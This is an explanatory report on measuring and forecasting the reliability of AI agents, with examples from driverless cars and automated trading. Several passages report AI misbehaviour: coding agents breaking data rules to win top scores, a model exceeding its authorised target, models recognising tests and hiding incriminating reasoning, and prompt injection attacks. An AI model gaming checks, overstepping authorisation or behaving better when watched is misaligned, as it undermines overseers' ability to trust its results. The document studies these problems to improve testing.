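Accuracy rose steadily over about two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups, using the Brier measurement for predictability. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured.

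Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The conference version of the paper corrects an error in the preprint's calculation of this measure, so older figures for it are out of date. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes budgeting difficult even when the answers are right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

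Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but the fault test was fairly mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent has to deal with only about one fault in ten, or roughly 2% of its calls.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most of the leading models handled reworded requests well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. A refund request allows only a few actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can send an agent to entirely different websites. Testing an agent with one carefully written instruction may therefore overestimate how well it will serve real users.

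To measure calibration, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Newer models' confidence matched their actual success rates much better than older models' did, and Anthropic's Claude models were the best calibrated. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

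Agents were worse at telling their successes from their failures. They had generally improved at this on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models there, keeping only the answers in which the agent was most confident would have worked no better than choosing answers at random. Only the confidence of Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave modest help. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat informative, but newer models were no better than older ones, and some were worse. An agent's average confidence can therefore match its success rate of about 70% without helping an airline decide which refunds to check.

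The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare.

### Results on newer models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the study, did much better in a test of everyday computer tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on each of 50 tasks. It fully succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the other six. By the formula above, its outcome consistency was 0.97.

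The agent still completed tasks in different ways. When cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded every time but took from two to seven rounds of actions. In the fastest run it applied one formula to all the rows, while in the slowest it entered formulas separately for successive rows. When the researchers sped up the connection between agent and computer, outcome consistency fell to 0.94. The agent now sometimes received a screenshot before a menu or window had opened.

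These results don't necessarily contradict those of Rabanser and colleagues. The tasks took fewer than six rounds of actions on average, and GAIA's harder questions take much longer.

Results vary more when the work is longer and the result is finely graded. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of agent software with a freely downloadable language model, running each pairing 52 times. Within a typical pairing, AUROC scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker of two pairings that used the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

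They estimate the number of runs each agent needs in such a comparison as

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{g^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $g$ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For the largest gap they saw between agents on each model, the formula gives between 39 and 113 runs. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

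Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on records that the agent was supposed to use only for checking. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores, so anyone who chose the best-scoring program without inspecting it would have chosen one from a run that broke the rules. The programs from the other runs kept only about a third of their improvement when the researchers tested them on flights from the following year. No number of repeats on the original data could have revealed this drop.

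### Whether errors become more random on longer tasks

If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its owner can learn to expect it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of a model's error is of this repeatable kind. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 when every error repeats exactly and 1 when all of the error comes from variance.

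Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1. Agent B averages 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.04, its variance is 0.16 and its error is 0.2. Its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8. Agent A's results never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-usual attempts had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

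Even this comparison doesn't prove that length causes randomness. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. For agents, causation can also run the other way: *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Larger models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' errors on easy questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that advanced AI might be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

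RobertM, a member of the forum LessWrong, disputed this in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. He accepted that the paper could have honestly reported a link with task length, but thought it presented the results on model size selectively and had little bearing on superintelligence. He also objected that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task still has an error-incoherence of 0.999.

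Replying under the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post were overstated, but they defended the link between incoherence and task length as "extremely robust". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The finding about task length matters more to somebody choosing an agent today than the dispute over superintelligence, although the tested models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

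The length of a task might affect how much an agent's results vary. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the task. The agent then succeeds 90% of the time on a 10-step task, 50% on a 69-step task and less than 1% on a 500-step task. Its outcome is hardest to predict at around 69 steps and becomes easy to predict again on very long tasks, where it nearly always fails. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a similar model but notes that real errors are not independent, since an agent that becomes confused tends to stay confused.

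*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes as either new or caused by earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of those in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third, because agents seldom noticed and corrected the first error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that planning and memory errors, such as forgetting an earlier instruction, dominate as tasks get longer. The later part of a failed run may therefore follow quite predictably from an early mistake, even though nobody could have predicted that mistake. If so, checking after the first few steps should prevent more mistakes than checking at the end.

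### Objections to measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues argue that such tests will still be needed as models improve. They accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep devising harder benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was much more consistent, which partly supports the opposing view that better models will make the tests unnecessary. But it fully succeeded in only 87% of runs, and an agent with that success rate on every task would have an outcome consistency of 0.55. Only repeated runs could show that nearly all of Astra's failures were on the same few tasks, which a user could then give to somebody else.

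People sometimes want variety. Someone who asks for ten ideas doesn't want the same idea ten times, and a poker player who always bets the same way soon loses. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out measurements that don't suit the purpose. An airline might not care whether an agent looks up the booking or the refund policy first, as long as customers with the same case get the same refund. An auditor who has to reconstruct each decision may also care about the order.

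The researchers also concede that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one set of supporting software on each. Using temperature zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people normally use. The later tests on web pages, physics software and spreadsheets cover more kinds of work, but outcomes barely varied in some and varied widely in others. An airline would learn more from testing an agent on fifty of its own past refund requests than from any of these averages.

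### A procedure for repeated tests

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Together with the studies above, this suggests the following steps for an airline or any other buyer.

1. Write down what counts as a failure, including a correct result that the agent reached by breaking a rule. Record the exact model, instructions, tools and settings, and use the settings planned for real work.
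2. Choose at least fifty tasks that represent the real work, and run each five times without changing anything. This will reveal large inconsistencies, but it gives only a rough success rate for any single task. If the true rate is 80%, the typical error is about 18 percentage points.
3. Run the most important tasks thirty times each, which cuts the typical error to about 7 points. Even thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, so rarer failures need other methods.
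4. Change one thing at a time and repeat the runs. Reword each request in five ways, rename or reformat some of the data, and make tools fail, sometimes permanently so that the agent can't succeed just by trying again. Include a few vague requests if real users will send them.
5. Inspect runs for broken rules before looking at their scores. To compare two agents, use the formula above to decide how many runs each one needs.
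6. Report how many tasks the agent always, sometimes and never completed, and not only the average. Add the success rate under each disturbance, the range of cost and time, and the actual success rate at each level of stated confidence. List violations separately, with their frequency and severity.
7. Date the report, and repeat the affected tests whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. A provider may update a hosted model without notice, so rerun a small fixed set of tasks every week or so as well.

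## Estimating rare behaviour that tests have not shown

An airline that reruns fifty test requests every week will notice common faults but will almost never see a failure that happens once in a million requests. A machine in heavy use may produce such failures every day. If no formal proof rules them out, someone has to estimate how often they will happen before any has occurred.

### The rule of three

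Suppose the cave drone has flown $n$ times without injuring anyone. Each flight has the same unknown chance $p$ of causing an injury, and the flights are independent, so an injury on one doesn't make an injury on another more or less likely. The probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would be less than 5% likely. Taking natural logarithms gives

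$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. After 300 flights without an injury, the 95% upper bound is about 1% per flight. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n bound, called the "rule of three", to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation. The rule works well for more than about thirty trials.

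Using the bound as an estimate of the rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose searching on foot injures a caver in one search out of 200. A cautious team might use the drone's 1% bound as its injury rate and send people instead. But the drone's injury rate is probably lower than 1%. Two common statistical methods that start from no particular opinion about $p$ give estimates of about one injury in 300 flights and one in 600. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about both the misuse of upper bounds and the disagreement between such methods. It recommends including everything already known, which for the drone might be its near misses and the cage around its rotors.

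### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

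without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

More ambitious claims need far more driving.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
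| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row is much larger than the first because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. That many deaths take longer to occur with a safer car, so its death rate is harder to measure.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are already on the roads.

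### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Waymo's fleet has now driven about that far. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
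| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes, but they were in about 180. They would also have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they were in three. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate of these serious crashes is very likely less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than expected at the human rate.

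The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately, and it acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. With one death, the bound would be about 1.7.

The 1.09 figure is also not quite the right comparison. It covers motorcycles and every type of road, and it is a rate of people killed per mile, while Waymo counts its own vehicles that were involved in crashes. The choice of unit can change the rate a lot. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

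The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since serious injuries and deaths both tend to come from violent crashes. But this argument is indirect and depends on driverless cars not having some rare type of crash that is unusually deadly.

### Whether all the miles test one machine

Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes the system and the way it is used don't change. Waymo's cars do not meet either condition.

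Waymo regularly updates its software, and its crash figures combine all the versions. The company correctly explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles without a death. Those miles alone give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Using all 271 million miles instead assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. But most of the software probably stayed the same between versions, so the earlier miles are still relevant. A sensible estimate is therefore somewhere between the one based on all the miles and the one based on the latest 20 million, but the mileage isn't enough to determine where.

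Pan and colleagues take a stricter view: evidence for a system's reliability expires when its model, data or tools change.

The mix of cities changes as well. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta for the first time in its June analysis, which covered 220 million miles up to March. Its cars drove roughly 50 million more miles in the next three months. For Atlanta, the company reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. At the human rate, they would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record can't yet show an improvement in serious crashes.

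Good results in some cities can also hide a poor one in another. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research group, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, the cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both results may be correct, since they count different crashes over different periods.

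The rule of three also assumes independent trials, but failures often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when four companies' test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have. Once the researchers allowed for this clustering, they could not distinguish Waymo's apparent slight improvement from no change.

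A clean record is weaker evidence when the tests are clustered. Suppose the drone made its 300 flights in only 30 caves, ten in each, and the danger depends almost entirely on the cave. The team then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper bound is nearer 10% than 1%.

### Ten failures a day

Software agents can act far more often than cars can drive. Suppose an agent has a one in ten million chance of deleting the wrong file each time it acts, and that all its copies together take a hundred million actions a day. The expected number of wrong deletions per day is

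$$10^{-7} \times 10^{8} = 10$$

A test of a million actions would have a 90% chance of containing no wrong deletions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million, the developer would need thirty million actions without a wrong deletion. Users would reach that number in about seven hours.

These failures may also cluster. If a particular type of file triggers the fault, there may be no failures for six days and seventy on the seventh.

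### Forecasting a language model's rare behaviour

A test that records only whether a failure happened leaves out how likely the failure was. A language model may refuse a dangerous request a hundred times in a row and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. The method has four steps.

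1. Collect some hundreds of queries of the kind that users will send, such as different attempts to get instructions for making a poisonous gas.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can mean sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the answer directly.
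3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ (psi), and keep the ten highest. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, $\ln S(\psi)$ falls roughly along a straight line: $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$. Fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores.
4. Extend the line. To forecast the worst of a million queries, find the score that only one query in a million would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

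Because the line is straight, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst has 0.1%. Between these two levels, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are as follows.

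| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5% |

A developer may care more about the chance that the behaviour happens at all. If each of $n$ queries gets one answer, that chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$ and $\prod$ means that all the terms are multiplied together. It can be high even when every query is nearly harmless. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, it is 63%.

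### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This fell to 72% over a wider range of tests, which included forecasts from as few as 100 queries. The average error in those tests was a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have missed by much more, mostly where the probabilities were very small. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten did worse, underestimating the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

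The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's data elsewhere, and varied the instructions that gave the model a job, such as health assistant. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the test made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. In those cases, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for a warning but too rough for a safety guarantee. The model may also act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

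The method assumes that real queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. It fails if users find new uses for the model or attackers change their approach. It also depends on only ten scores, so a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different line. The line may also bend beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a deployment with a billion queries is a million times larger than a test with a thousand. The method also can't forecast the hazards that ISO 21448 classes as unknown and unsafe, because somebody has to name a behaviour before its probability can be measured.

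### Attackers and identical copies

Attackers search for rare failures that ordinary users would meet only by accident. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in one internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better by learning from each attempt, and once they find an attack that works, they can repeat or publish it.

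OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns of a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a fixed budget. This is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve than an average over attacks. It is still imperfect, because the attackers are AI models and may miss a method a person would think of.

Identical copies can also fail together. Suppose a company has a second copy of an agent check the first one's work, and each copy misses a certain kind of mistake once in 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would miss the mistake once in a million cases. If both copies fail in the same cases, they will both miss it once in 1,000, and the second copy will catch nothing that the first one missed. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed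 together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests but recognises 80% of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises all the tests, the result gives no bound on its behaviour in use.

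OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result of this kind. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is much too large to be luck, but zero failures in, say, 300 cases would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra may have passed because it recognised the test.

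OpenAI has since made a similar concession in an update to the system card, stating that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should consider the lack of failures alongside the findings on test recognition. One way to study test recognition is to look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. So a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

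Researchers can sometimes measure how much a model's recognition of tests affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition inside the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. That is reassuring about one model, but the problem may be growing. Longterm Wiki reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model was so aware of being tested.

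The tests that matter most may be the easiest for a model to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model's clear remarks about being tested appeared mainly in places such as the most extreme scenarios. Developers usually have to build extreme scenarios to find out whether a model would do something terrible.

Incidents outside the planned tests can change a developer's risk estimate more than a long series of passed tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

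### Replaying real use

A model is less likely to recognise a test made of real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release. The company replays users' past conversations, substituting the new model for the old one, and counts the unwanted behaviour. In these replays, the model mentioned tests and grading in its written reasoning about as often as it did in real use, unlike in traditional tests.

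OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a check of the method in which researchers recorded predictions for twenty kinds of unwanted behaviour before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency then changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predictions from the replays were right about the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

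This method is biased towards the past, because old conversations don't include the new kinds of work that users may give a more capable model. Agents are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and earlier results that a replay has to imitate. The number of replays also limits what the method can show about rare behaviour. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. If a behaviour never appeared in those tasks, the rule of three would show only that it happens in fewer than about one task in 18,000.

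Simulations of car crashes have a similar bias. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to estimate reliably from miles driven. But the reconstructions include only crashes that people had, so they leave out any that a human driver would never cause, such as the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of a person.

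### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can try to cause a rare failure instead of waiting for one. They can write hostile prompts, have another AI model generate thousands of them, or break the tools an agent relies on. The rescue team could fly its drone with a dusty lens, a low battery and a bat-sized toy on a string.

A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its difficult tests do not represent those in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues describe two ways a search can mislead. It may find a failure that occurs only with an input too strange for any user to send, or it may miss a failure that users will encounter because it tried the wrong inputs.

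Comparisons between models can also be unfair. OpenAI built some of its tests from prompts that had defeated its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. The company took half the prompts in one set of tests from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not only learned to resist familiar attacks.

Testers can turn the result of a search into a rate if they know how common the dangerous conditions are. Suppose the drone hits a wall on two of 100 flights with both a dusty lens and a low battery, and one real flight in 10,000 has both. This combination then causes about

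$$\frac{2}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

or two collisions per million flights. Finding this out took 100 flights instead of millions. But the answer covers only this combination, and it is no better than the team's guess about how often dust and a low battery occur together.

### Increasing use in stages

A developer can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by increasing use gradually. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, with rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in. The rule of three gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. After $n$ flights without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is $3/n$ per flight. At that rate, the team should expect 0.3 injuries if the next stage adds a tenth as many flights, and three if it doubles the total.

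Growing in small stages takes longer. Going from 300 flights to 30,000 takes about 49 stages if the total grows by 10% at each stage, but only seven if it doubles. After a major software update, the team should go back to a smaller stage because the update partly resets the count.

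## Predicting what several machines do together

The more drones a rescue team uses, the more likely two of them are to meet in the same passage. Each drone may have a rule for blocked passages that tells it to back up two metres, wait three seconds and try again. The rule works well when a rope swings across the way. But two drones that meet head-on will back up, wait and return at the same time, repeating this until their batteries run low. Even a year of testing either drone alone might not reveal this problem.

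The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of machines. If one drone has ten choices at each step, five drones have $10^5$, or 100,000, combinations. Over two steps they have ten billion possible sequences, as many as a single drone has over ten steps.

Each drone is also part of the other drones' situation, because its lamp, downwash and position change what they sense. When the team updates one drone's software, the others meet different situations, so their test records become less relevant even though nobody has changed those drones. Machines that react to one another quickly can also go through many rounds of reaction before a person notices the first.

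### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an out-of-print book about fly genetics listed on Amazon for more than $1 million. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each setting their price automatically based on the other's (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011).

According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath priced the book at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, to slightly undercut it. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed the markup because it would have to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it. Each rule makes sense on its own. If the other seller's price stays at $100, profnath settles at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06.

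Together, they multiply the price in every round by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

Suppose bordeebook starts at $100.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 4 | $203.73 | $258.86 |
| 5 | $258.42 | $328.35 |

After 52 rounds, bordeebook's price is more than $23 million. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% would halve their prices in about 35 rounds. Neither seller could have found the problem by checking its own multiplier, because whether prices rise or fall depends on the product of both.

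The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, somebody at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97 in response. The sellers changed their prices only about once a day, so a person had weeks to notice. Programs that react within a millisecond could complete 52 rounds in about a tenth of a second.

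### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account at length in their study of the trading records, also titled *The Flash Crash*.

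At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That limit looks cautious, because a seller who makes up a small part of the market should not move it much.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold few contracts at a time, so they soon resold what they had bought, often to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All these trades counted toward volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose.

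A simplified calculation shows how the loop works. Let $V_n$ be the volume in minute $n$, $B$ the volume that has nothing to do with the fund, and $k$ the number of times that each contract the fund sells changes hands within the minute. Then

$$V_{n+1} = B + 0.09\,k\,V_n$$

If each contract changes hands five times, the volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$, and the fund sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if the volume were just $B$. If each changes hands twelve times, $0.09k$ is 1.08, and the volume grows every minute, as the price of the fly book did. In practice, the growth stops when traders run out of money or stop buying.

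By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were waiting, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades happen until an auction sets the new starting price.

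When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling under the same rule for several more minutes. The price had crashed before the pause and recovered after it with the same program running, so nobody could have predicted the result from the program alone.

The pause applied only to the futures exchange. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

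### The dispute over causes

The seller, Waddell & Reed, replied that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). But the sale was concentrated in a few minutes, so it is fairer to compare it with the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries than with the whole day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues found that those holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

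Many people criticised the official account, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested it, according to Fortune (2016). Attention later turned to Navinder Sarao, a trader who tried to make others think the price would fall by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to one count of this "spoofing" and one of wire fraud. The CFTC found that his actions contributed to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders (*Release Number 7486-16*). Aldrich and colleagues instead blame market conditions combined with the large sale. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

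These explanations are partly compatible, since fake orders could have slightly worsened an unsettled market before the large sale. An article in Nautilus compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, whose many parts affect one another quickly and in complicated ways. Looking for one cause in such a system may be a mistake.

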